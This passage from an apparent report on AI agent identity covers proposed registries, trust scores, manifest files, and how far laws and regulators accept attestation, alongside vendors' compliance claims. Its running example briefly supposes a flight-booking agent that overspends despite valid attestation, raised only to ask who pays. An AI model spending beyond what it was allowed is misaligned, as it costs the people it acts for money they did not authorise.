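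Other agent identity schemes are proposals. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft from May, is modelled on the system that manages internet domain names. A governing authority would set the rules, registry operators would keep the records, and registrars would check hardware attestations and issue login tokens that existing software can read. This would spare each platform from doing its own checks, but it would give one authority a great deal of power over who may operate an agent. Fane's *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026) proposes an identity that includes a trust score based on the agent's behaviour. Jernalczyk's *AgentManifest* (2026) has a similar name to OPAQUE's project but describes a file that lists what a website offers to agents.

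### Whether the law accepts attestation

Otsuka and colleagues list the main rules relevant to AI identity in the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore. None of the entries mentions attestation as evidence of compliance, but the list is only an overview and may omit laws or regulators that accept it. Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in the concept paper on agent identity published by NIST, the American standards institute. They also report that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. If the flight agent overspends despite a valid attestation, contracts and general law therefore determine who pays.

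Companies that sell attestation make stronger claims. The Agent Manifest page links its signed human approvals to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and OPAQUE writes that new regulations increasingly demand proof of what software ran. AWS presents attested keys as a way to protect personal data. These are the companies' own interpretations, and no regulator has to accept them. The flight agent's developer can submit its attestations to an authority as technical evidence but should not assume that they replace a legally required assessment or document.
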